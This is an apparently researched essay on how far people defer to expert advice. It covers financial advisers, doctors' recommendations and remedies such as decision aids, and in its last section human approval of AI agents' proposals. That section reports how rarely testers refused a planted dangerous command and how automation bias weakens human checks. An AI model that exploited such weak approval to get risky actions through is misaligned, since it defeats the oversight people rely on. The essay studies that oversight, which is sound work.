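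To find out how much of this depended on the adviser, the researchers used adviser fixed effects. A fixed effect is a number that the statistical model estimates for each adviser, showing how far that adviser's clients sit above or below what their traits would predict:

risky share = prediction from the client's traits + adviser's fixed effect + remainder

If a client's traits predict 60% in stocks and her adviser's fixed effect is +10 points, the model predicts 70%. If a colleague with a fixed effect of −10 points advised her instead, the model would predict 50%.

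| What the model includes | Variation in risky share explained |
|---|---|
| Client's traits only | 12% |
| Adviser only | 22% |
| Both | 30% |

The adviser's identity predicts a client's risk better than everything the firms recorded about the client. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th adds 20 percentage points to the share of a client's portfolio in risky assets. Advisers mattered even more for the share of stock money that went into Canadian funds, where clients' traits explained 4% of the variation and advisers explained another 24%.

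These percentages describe differences between clients, so the 22% is not the share of decisions that advisers make. Neither factor explains the remaining 70% of the variation in risky share.

Matching is another possible explanation. Cautious people may look for a cautious adviser, or find one through cautious friends. All of that adviser's clients would then hold few stocks because they wanted to, and the fixed effect would measure their preferences instead of the adviser's influence. The same problem arose at Hill, the imaginary clinic where patients wanted what their doctors recommended.

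Foerster and colleagues followed clients who had to change advisers because the old one died, retired or resigned, not because they were looking for someone who shared their views. Their portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and toward what the new adviser's clients held. An earlier version of the paper, *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), also includes a fixed effect for each client who switched, which captures any lasting preference, whether or not the firm had recorded it. These client effects explained 30% of the variation, and adding adviser effects raised the figure to 45%.

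So matching can't be the full explanation. People hire an adviser partly to avoid having to choose, and many of these clients had presumably delegated the decision. But they should be bothered by how little the result depended on who they were.

Clients also paid a lot for the advice. Advised portfolios cost 2.5% a year, 1.5 points more than life-cycle funds, which reduce risk automatically as the investor ages. If returns before fees are the same, an extra 1.5% a year leaves a client with about 26% less after 20 years. But the 2014 version estimates that having an adviser raised the share of a household's portfolio in risky assets by about 30 points. If stocks earn 6 points a year more than safe assets, that adds 1.8 points to the annual return. The same version put the extra fees at 1.7%, so clients took more risk for almost no extra return.

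### Advisers who take their own advice

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that most Canadian advisers invested their own money just as they told their clients to, which suggests that commissions alone don't explain why advisers recommend expensive funds. The advisers traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive, actively managed funds and diversified too little across markets. After fees, both advisers and clients earned about 3% a year less than they should have.

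In a 2017 version covering 3,276 advisers, low-cost funds that track the market made up 1.2% of the average adviser's own portfolio and 1.5% of the average client's, according to CXO Advisory, a site that summarizes investment research.

Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers kept investing the same way after they left the industry, when they had no clients to impress. This suggests that they hadn't held bad funds just to tell clients "I own this myself". But in *Costly Financial Advice*, an earlier version of the paper, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015) found that advisers did sometimes act on conflicts of interest by making trades that served only themselves. Commissions may also affect what the business teaches advisers and who enters it, since people who think expensive funds are a waste of money are unlikely to enjoy selling them.

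Doctors often recommend treatments they wouldn't choose for themselves, so a patient has some reason to wonder whether her doctor would make the same choice. These advisers do choose for themselves what they recommend to clients, but their advice is still poor. A client who asks "What would you do?" gets an honest answer and loses money by following it. Telling her about the adviser's commission wouldn't help much either, because the adviser would give the same advice without a commission.

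Aghion and Tirole's model does not cover advisers who are sincerely mistaken, because its informed advisers are never wrong about the options. A sincerely mistaken adviser looks well informed and trustworthy, the two qualities that make it reasonable to rubber-stamp a recommendation.

Some evidence on financial advice is more favorable. Kramer and Lensink studied Dutch investors and found that advice improved returns for a given level of risk and reduced how often people traded. The advised investors had been assigned to particular advisers by chance, which removes much of the bias that arises when investors and advisers choose each other. But chance didn't determine who had an adviser, so advised and unadvised investors may still have differed in other ways.

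### When clients are more independent

The settings differ in several ways that might affect how far people follow an expert.

| | Early prostate cancer | Statins | Guilty plea | Investments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Survival, continence, sex | A heart attack, perhaps years away | Prison, a criminal record | Retirement savings |
| Feedback | Side effects, but no view of the other treatment | A cholesterol test | A sentence, but no view of the trial | Regular statements, which market swings make hard to read |
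| Ease of leaving | Moderate | High, since the patient can skip the pills | Low with a court-appointed lawyer | High |
| Expert's own interest | Specialists favor what they do | Usually small | A plea saves the lawyer a trial | Commissions |
| Repetition | Usually one decision | Every day | Often one decision | For years |

High stakes don't seem to make people more independent. The veterans with prostate cancer went against a clear recommendation less often than the Massachusetts patients turned down a statin. Making repeated decisions and being able to leave an adviser easily aren't enough either, because investors have both advantages and their portfolios still follow the adviser. They get plenty of feedback, but a client whose fund rose 8% can't tell from the statement that a cheaper one would have risen 10%.

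Two other features look more promising as explanations. One is whether the advice needs the person to keep acting on it. A patient has to take a statin for it to work, while an investor who does nothing keeps whatever the adviser set up. The other is whether the advice clashes with something people know for themselves, which is when the students accused of cheating resisted it best. This comparison covers only a few very different settings, measured in different ways, so it can suggest explanations but not test them.

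Agreement is also harder to interpret when clients can easily leave. A client who thinks her adviser is wrong can move her account instead of arguing, and then she isn't counted as a client who disagreed. Foerster and colleagues reasonably excluded clients who switched advisers by choice, since their preferences might have changed at the same time, but some of those clients were probably the most independent in the data.

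## What makes patients' choices more independent

The students accused of cheating resisted bad advice best when they knew something the adviser didn't. Most attempts to make patients more independent also try to give them knowledge before the doctor recommends anything. Others train the doctor, encourage the patient to speak up, or change the arrangements around the visit. Researchers have tested many of these remedies but have seldom checked whether patients received different treatment as a result.

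### Decision aids

A decision aid is a booklet, video or website that sets out the options with their benefits and harms and helps people work out which of these matter most to them. It affects the early steps of a shared decision, before the recommendation.

Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, has collected the trials. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), the reviewers compared aids with usual care in 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Usual care could mean general information or nothing at all. They found that:

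- People with an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on tests of knowledge.
- They were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks.
- They were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. If 25 of every 100 patients would normally do so, 18 would with an aid.
- They were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values.

The last result matters most here, but only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it. Cochrane's public summary, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, gives this as the reason for only moderate confidence in the result.

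An "informed choice that matches values" also combines knowledge with a match to the patient's values, so an aid can raise the total by improving only one. *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* (Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues, 2026) used a measure of this kind with 581 Danish patients who had severe arthritis of the hip or knee. It counted a decision as good if the patient knew the main facts and received their preferred treatment. Under usual care, 44% of patients met both conditions, and another 29% received the treatment they preferred but didn't know enough. Teaching that 29% the facts would have raised the score to 73%, or 1.66 times as high, without changing anyone's treatment. Better knowledge could therefore account for much of the Cochrane result.

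The Danish aid didn't achieve even that. Ten surgeons took a three-hour course and went through the aid with patients during the visit, while ten others worked as usual. Good decisions were about equally common in the two groups (43% and 44%), and 58% of patients in each were well informed. The aid may have changed some choices, at least for a while. Surgeons scheduled about 65% of patients in the aid group for an operation, compared with 87% of the others. Six months later, 79% of the aid group and 88% of the others had had one, a difference that could be due to chance. The knee patients in the aid group also rated their health better at the start, so some may have needed surgery less.

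### Why an aid may not change the treatment

Every veteran in the prostate cancer study by Scherr and colleagues had a decision aid, and the urologist's recommendation still prevailed. This is compatible with the Cochrane review, because the study had no comparison group without an aid and so can't show what aids achieve. The recommendation might have had even more influence without them.

*Head to head randomized trial of two decision aids for prostate cancer*, the trial that supplied the aids, also helps explain the limits of their influence. One booklet used plain language and patients' stories, and encouraged men to take part in the decision. The other was harder to read and included little about taking part. Men given the plain booklet were more interested in sharing the decision before the visit, but there was no clear difference afterward. The researchers told the urologists that patients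 had received a booklet, but didn't train them or ask them to change anything. In more than a third of visits, the urologist left surveillance out of the options.

A decision aid can inform a patient and shift his preference, but this doesn't affect his treatment much if he follows a doctor's recommendation that doesn't take his knowledge or preference into account. Even with these aids, the men answered only about half of the knowledge questions correctly.

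The kind of decision probably also affects how independently patients choose. About a fifth of the trials in the Cochrane review concerned screening for bowel, prostate or breast cancer, which a person can decline by not turning up.

### Training clinicians

If doctors don't use what patients tell them, the obvious remedy is to train the doctors. Training targets the middle of the consultation, when the doctor should ask about the patient's values and fit the recommendation to them.

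Another Cochrane review, *Interventions for increasing the use of shared decision making by healthcare professionals* (Légaré, Adekpedjou and colleagues, 2018), covers 87 studies of ways to encourage shared decisions. Fifteen targeted only the professionals, through methods such as courses and reminders. Observers rated these professionals 0.70 standard deviations higher at sharing decisions than others, which would be about ten points on the OPTION scale. Patients' ratings barely differed (0.03). In studies that targeted both patients and professionals, the gains were 1.10 in observers' ratings and 0.13 in patients' ratings. The reviewers rated nearly all this evidence as low or very low certainty and concluded that it is uncertain whether any of the methods work.

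Sepucha, Chang and colleagues (2024) report in *Shared Decision-Making in Colorectal Cancer Screening for Older Adults* that only two of the 87 studies recorded whether patients received the care they preferred, and neither found a clear effect. Their own trial measured this, with 59 primary care doctors in Massachusetts and Maine and 466 patients aged 76 to 85. At that age, bowel cancer screening brings less benefit and more harm, so patients can reasonably continue with colonoscopy, switch to a stool test or stop. All the doctors received reminders to discuss this choice, and about half also took a two-hour online course with scripts for raising the subject of stopping.

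Over the next year, 51% of the trained doctors' patients and 46% of the others received the approach they preferred. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect one of that size reliably. The results vary much more with what patients wanted:

| What the patient preferred | Patients | Received it |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 116 | 44% |
| Stool test | 161 | 47% |
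| No more screening | 97 | 95% |
| Not sure | 75 | Counted as 0% |

Patients who wanted no test nearly always went without one, because testing requires somebody to order a test and the patient to complete it. The pandemic also made colonoscopies hard to book. Excluding people who were unsure raises the overall rate from 49% to 58% and narrows the gap between the two groups of doctors from 4.7 points to 2.7.

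A bigger problem for our purposes is that patients stated their preference after the visit. A reluctant woman whose doctor talked her into a colonoscopy would count as a success if she then had one. The trial therefore measures whether patients followed through on a preference, not whether they formed it independently. The course had some effect on consultations, since trained doctors discussed screening in 72% of visits and the others in 60%.

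### Helping patients ask and object

A question prompt list is a sheet of questions that a patient can take into the consultation. *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials with 2,678 patients. Patients who had a list asked more questions and were more engaged in the decision, especially if someone also showed them how to use it. However, at least five of the trials found no clear increase in questions, and none of the 14 appears to have measured whether the lists changed which treatment patients chose.

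People who are given a list of questions may not use it. *Randomized Trial of the Choosing Wisely Consumer Questions* describes an earlier Australian trial in which researchers gave families of intensive care patients a printed list of questions before a meeting with the doctors. Few families used the list, and those who received it felt no more included than other families. There was little room for improvement, since 87% of the families without the list felt "very included".

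Communication training lets patients practice communicating or watch others do it. The Italian guideline *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients* summarizes a review of 32 trials. Training increased patients' participation in eight of the ten trials that measured it, and trained patients received more information in seven of ten. Five of the six trials that measured health or treatment outcomes found no clear benefit or mixed results.

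Objecting to a recommendation seems harder to teach than asking about it. Scherr randomly assigned men facing a possible prostate cancer diagnosis to a decision aid alone or the aid plus a video showing how to take part in the visit. The video made men more confident about voicing concerns and asking for referrals, but no more confident about being assertive. In the larger German trial, training led patients to ask about alternatives but not to object more often.

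A doctor could instead give patients explicit permission to disagree by saying, "Some patients decide against what I recommend, and I'd want to know if you were leaning that way." This takes a few seconds and addresses the fear of seeming difficult more directly than a list of questions does. But there seems to be no evidence that it leads patients to voice disagreement, let alone that it changes their treatment.

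### Changing the arrangements

A pause between the recommendation and the decision lets a patient reconsider without the doctor in the room, and it doesn't require anyone to be braver or more skilled. In the Dutch pancreatic cancer study by Graus and colleagues, 67% of patients who had a pause used the online decision aid, compared with 38% of those who didn't. But the study didn't randomly assign the pauses, and patients who had already made up their minds may have wanted neither a pause nor the aid.

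*Effects of structured involvement of the primary care team versus standard care* reports a randomized trial of offering patients a 20-minute appointment with their family doctor between a cancer diagnosis and the treatment decision. The doctor told them that they had a choice and suggested questions to ask at the hospital. The design is promising because the family doctor isn't the one proposing the treatment. However, the trial focused on satisfaction and healthcare use, neither of which shows whose preference determined the treatment.

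A second opinion gives the patient another recommendation to compare with the first. It helps most if it comes from a different specialty, since two surgeons may share the same bias. Angela Fagerlin, interviewed in *Urologists and radiation oncologists often differ in prostate cancer treatment recommendations* (Clarke, 2023), argued that such differences are a reason to involve patients more. A man who hears two experts disagree learns that more than one answer is sensible, and he can't simply do what the doctor says. He may still follow whichever doctor he saw last or liked better.

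Second opinions can also correct poor advice. According to *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions*, only about half of the first opinions at one cancer center were complete and in line with national guidelines. People who seek a second opinion may have had better reason than most to doubt the first. A trial that randomly offered patients an appointment with a second specialty would give a much better estimate of how often the appointment changes their choice.

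Doctors could also have a record of the patient's values before they recommend anything. Collecting one is practical, and *Preference Elicitation and Treatment Decision-Making Among Men Diagnosed With Prostate Cancer* (Diefenbach, Marziliano and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of software that does it. But stating a preference isn't enough, since most of Hamann's patients gave up their first choice when later advice contradicted it. The record has to reach the doctor in time to affect the recommendation, and the doctor has to use it.

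Removing a default affects the last step of a decision. Patients chose differently when advance directives had no option already marked with an X, but if a patient leaves the question blank, the hospital's usual practice still applies by default.

### What independence costs

Decision aids need not take much of the doctor's time. According to Stacey and colleagues, consultations did not run longer when patients used the aid beforehand, although only five small trials measured this. Using one during the visit added 1.5 minutes, or half an hour a day for a doctor who did so with 20 patients. The Danish visits ran 3.9 minutes longer. Second opinions take far more time, about four hours of work for each patient at the cancer center.

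Some patients don't want the extra responsibility. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* (Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues, 2020) pooled surveys of 7,169 patients. Only 5.5% preferred a passive role, but 62% wanted to share the decision. Most of that 62% presumably want to hear the doctor's opinion, so a doctor who refused to recommend anything would disappoint them.

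The most serious drawback of greater independence is that patients may reject good advice. In the earlier example, where doctor and patient disagreed about which treatment had the better survival rate, the doctor was right six times out of seven. If 14 such patients were led to insist on their own view, 12 would get the worse treatment and two the better one. This is a strong argument against simply making patients more skeptical, but it is much weaker when doctor and patient disagree about which outcome is worth having.

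Decision aids didn't increase regret in the Cochrane review, which is reassuring, but people can be content with a poor choice, especially if they never see how the alternative would have turned out. According to NZ Doctor, no study in the review measured "preference-linked health outcomes", such as whether men who most wanted to avoid incontinence did avoid it.

### How a trial should measure success

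A trial that counts only departures from advice can mistake a harmful remedy for a good one. Suppose that doctors choose between two treatments for 100 patients, and that under usual care 70 of their recommendations fit the patient's informed values and 30 don't. Three imaginary remedies might then work like this:

| | Usual care | Patients distrust all advice | Patients spot advice that doesn't fit | Doctors ask about values first |
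|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that fit | 70 | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| Of these, patients reject | 7 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| Recommendations that don't fit | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Of these, patients reject | 3 | 9 | 18 | 1 |
| Total departures from advice | 10 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Choices that fit the patient's values | 66 | 58 | 81 | 82 |

General distrust leads patients to depart from advice most often and to make the worst choices. When doctors ask first, patients depart from advice no more often than before, but 16 more of them get a treatment that suits them. Researchers therefore need to measure the share of choices that fit patients' values, and to count departures from advice that fits those values separately from departures from advice that doesn't.

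Researchers need to know what each informed patient preferred before the recommendation, and the Danish and bowel screening trials both asked too late. They should also ask what matters to the patient, because a preferred treatment may rest on a misunderstanding, but they shouldn't infer the right treatment from a single concern. *Personal preferences and discordant prostate cancer treatment choice in an intervention trial* (Bosco, Halpenny and Berry, 2012), for example, counted a choice as a match if a man was concerned about sexual function and chose radiation. But a man with that concern who feared the cancer even more might sensibly choose surgery.

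Finally, researchers should ask patients in a trial how much say they want. Someone who is unsure and knowingly leaves the choice to her doctor would count as a failure in both trials, though she may have got what she wanted. *Development of a core outcome set* (Hoffmann, Butterworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for agreeing on which outcomes all trials of shared decision-making should measure. If that set includes a preference recorded before the recommendation, later reviewers will be able to tell much more about who decided.

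## Human approval of proposals made by AI

A programmer asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to tidy up a project. The agent asks for her permission before it runs a command that could change or delete files. Her position is much like a patient's, because she can refuse the proposal but the system making it may know more than she does. Doctors are in the same position when they use software that suggests a diagnosis or a drug.

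Human approval constrains an AI system designed to defer to it only to the extent that the human can recognize bad proposals and refuses them. If she approves nearly everything, she has formal authority, but the system has most of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that this can be sensible when the system is usually right and serves her aims. Her safety then depends on the system meeting those conditions rather than on her approval.

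Some laws rely on human approval of AI proposals. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. EU data protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Both rules assume that the person who signs off adds some judgment of their own.

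### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in everyday use, users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests for permission. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had also written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Users approve 97% of the agent's commands, but this doesn't prove that they are careless. If only 3% of the commands deserve to be refused, someone who checks perfectly will also approve 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan is easier to judge because the user knows what she wants done, whereas judging a command takes technical knowledge. Some plan rejections are probably just requests for changes, though, so the two rates measure slightly different things.

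Two studies of the same antibiotic recommendation system show that an agreement rate reveals little by itself. In *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* (Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025), 65 specialists in Peru saw cases of blood infection together with the system's recommendation, and their own judgment agreed with it in 87.8% of 90 evaluations. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists* (Gómez de la Torre, Frenkel and colleagues, 2026) asked 194 doctors to choose a treatment for urinary infections and compared their answers with the system's. Their first choices agreed with the system's in only 50.9% of 224 evaluations.

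Some doctors may have deferred when the recommendation was in front of them, since it led to a change of treatment in 69% of the cases in the first study. But comparing the two studies doesn't establish this, because the second also used a much stricter definition of agreement. The drug, the dose, the interval between doses and the length of treatment all had to match, so a doctor who picked the right drug for seven days instead of five counted as disagreeing.

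The lower figure isn't evidence of good independent judgment either, because when doctors and the system disagreed, a panel of experts who didn't know which recommendation was which preferred the system's in more than 90% of cases. Infectious disease specialists, who were the best equipped to judge for themselves, agreed with the system more often than other doctors did (65.7% against 44.2%), presumably because both they and the system tended to find the right answer. Employees of the company that makes the system co-wrote both studies, so the panel's verdict should be treated with some caution.

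### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers need to know which proposals are bad to distinguish checking from deference, and the surest way is to plant bad ones. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for Anthropic to work with the programming agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt.

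Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the number blocked to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

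Doctors did better in a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. Half the doctors were given unaltered recommendations, and the other half were given a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

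| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three without errors, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group got about 62% of the altered ones right, nearly 30 percentage points less than they would have with good advice. They evidently still resisted many of the errors. Every doctor had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

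Earlier experiments had given mixed results. In one published in 2023, 83 Canadian psychiatrists, most of them still in training, rated treatment recommendations for an imaginary patient with depression. On a five-point scale, they gave the correct recommendations 3.4 on average and the incorrect ones 1.8. They rated correct advice lower if they thought it came from AI than if they thought another psychiatrist had written it. But they only had to rate the advice, not choose a treatment. In a related experiment, psychiatrists also found bad recommendations less useful, yet they still chose worse drugs when they received them.

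People without professional training are easier to mislead. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to randomly give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

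Participants consulted the chatbot on only about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence by about 12 points out of 100, although half its answers were wrong. In a second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice.

An approver who can't tell whether a proposal is sound needs to be willing to admit it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know*", tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, because the language model they used nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In the experiment that also measured confidence,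 these were the results when no money was at stake:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 30 | 76 |

In another of the experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request, and the share of participants who declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. An approval prompt works roughly this way, since the proposal is already on the screen when the person starts to think about it. However, people taking an online quiz about films have little reason to care whether they are right.

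### When the errors are the system's own

Researchers who plant errors usually plant many, and choose ones that will test people. Real systems may be wrong less often or in more obvious ways. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in only 12 of those did the pathologist do harm by adopting its error. The definition of harm was strict, and some of the pathologists would probably have been wrong about the other cases anyway. But they still did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because a pathologist can check the AI's answer against the tissue.

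In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer exam-style questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. The researchers did not alter the AI's errors. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

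In 48 cases, the doctor's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw nothing in the cited sources to support the AI's, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought a source did support it. The citations may not fully explain this difference, because a wrong answer that seems to have support is probably more plausible anyway. Still, a doctor can read the sources, as an approver should, and abandon a right answer.

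A high refusal rate can be as misleading as a high approval rate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, but the advice was right three quarters of the time, and about two thirds of the overrides rejected correct advice. As with patients, a better measure of healthy independence is how much more often people reject bad proposals than good ones.

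| | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 39% | 28% | 11 points |
| Shaw and Nave, when people consulted the chatbot | 20% | 7% | 13 points |
| Chanda and colleagues, when either the doctor or the AI was right, but not both | 65% | 36% | 29 points |

A perfect judge would score 100. One of the first two groups rejected far more AI advice than the other, but both were about equally poor at telling good advice from bad. The dermatology doctors did better, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because Shaw and Nave used wrong answers that most people find tempting, and the doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

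### Whether expertise protects people

Human approval helps, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
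|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were good, the three groups performed almost identically. An employer who checked only their usual accuracy could not have known that the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to catch an error.

Experts also make the mistake of rejecting correct AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalyzed an experiment on judging art and similarly found that participants who better resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI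 was right. So an organization can't simply pick the most skeptical people to approve AI proposals.

People with no expertise may have nothing to check an AI's advice against. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), lay people used AI to diagnose themselves. They became more confident when the AI confirmed their first guess and often changed their minds when it contradicted them, whether or not the AI was right. Most participants were under 35, and older people may react differently.

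### Remedies that researchers have tested

The easiest remedy is a warning that AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on such remedies and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how they used its diagnoses. More specific information seems to work better. In three kinds of task, people caught more of a system's errors when researchers described where it tends to fail. This makes sense, since a general warning applies equally to every proposal and so doesn't help people decide which to check.

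Explanations are less dependable. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers by making them easier to check. The dermatology study shows that sources have limits too. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

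The format of an AI's explanation can affect how often doctors repeat its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three explanation formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12 points more accurate than those without AI, while those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses were barely more accurate. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists repeated it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% when a wrong diagnosis came with step-by-step reasoning. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives should encourage people to consider more than one. But the AI was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and some radiologists may have made the same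 mistake independently.

Having people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's seems to help less than supporters of the idea might expect. *AI Consilium* summarizes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Doctors diagnosed better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. The dermatology doctors had also answered first, and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI disagreed, much as Hamann's patients gave way to late advice. Judging first does leave a record of what the person thought, which can later show whether the AI changed their mind.

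The most effective remedy so far may be to tell people the correct answer soon after the AI advises them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. For some people the AI always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for a wrong one. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people came to trust the reliable AI far more than the unreliable one (67% of the time against 21%). Without this feedback, people couldn't tell which kind of AI they had, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

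Feedback is often late or missing where approval matters most. A programmer may not discover for months that a command she approved exposed her customers' data, and a manager who rejects a job applicant on a system's advice never learns how well the applicant would have done.

Paying people for correct answers helps a little. When participants in one of the film experiments could gain or lose ten cents per question, those with AI asked for its advice slightly less often and answered 17% correctly, up from 10%. This was still well below the 28% scored by people without AI who had no money at stake. Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback on each answer, and people still did worse when the AI was wrong.

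### How far the comparison with patients holds

Human approval of AI proposals ought to work better than a patient's approval of a doctor's advice, because people have less reason to fear offending software. A programmer who refuses to let an agent run a command doesn't have to worry that it will think her difficult or help her less well tomorrow. If fear of the expert's reaction were the main reason people go along with advice, they should reject bad proposals from AI fairly freely.

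In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, people trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. People had less reason to trust the human advisers, who were other participants rather than doctors, but they also had little reason to fear them. Much deference therefore seems to come from confidence in the adviser or reluctance to check the advice, and it would remain even if patients lost all fear of their doctors. Social influence still plays some part, since flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

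Approvals of AI proposals are also easier to study than approvals of human experts' recommendations. Software can record every proposal, the response and how long the person took. An employer can slip a harmless test into a stream of permission requests, whereas a hospital can't have surgeons recommend the wrong operation to see whether patients object. In Anthropic's study, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Employers can't tell from the approval rate whether approvers are still paying attention, but regular tests of this kind would show it.

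In other ways the approver of AI proposals is worse off than the patient. A man with early prostate cancer makes one large decision and usually has weeks to make it. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day, most of them routine, while trying to finish something else. Like a doctor, the agent selects and describes the options, and it can divide a task into many small commands, each of which looks reasonable when the programmer can't see where they lead. If the default is to let the work continue, refusing takes more effort than approving.

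A person approving an AI's proposal also often has less to contribute than a patient, who at least knows her own values. Someone asked whether a command is safe has no comparable knowledge to add. Nearly all the experiments with wrong AI advice use questions with a correct answer, where following a better-informed adviser is easiest to defend. They may therefore underestimate how well people would protect their own aims against a system that had misunderstood those aims.

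Finally, patients mostly live with the results of their own choices, while many people who approve AI proposals do so on behalf of others. The law can give these approvers a reason to be careful. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing AI-written documents with invented citations, treating the errors as the lawyers' failure to check. But if approvers lack the time or skill to check, holding them responsible mainly determines who gets blamed.

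The gap between commands and plans suggests asking people for approval less often, and about things they are better placed to judge. Users reject 39% of plans, perhaps because they read them properly, or perhaps because they like to make adjustments. Anthropic's test used only commands, so it doesn't show whether people would be better at spotting a dangerous plan than a dangerous command.
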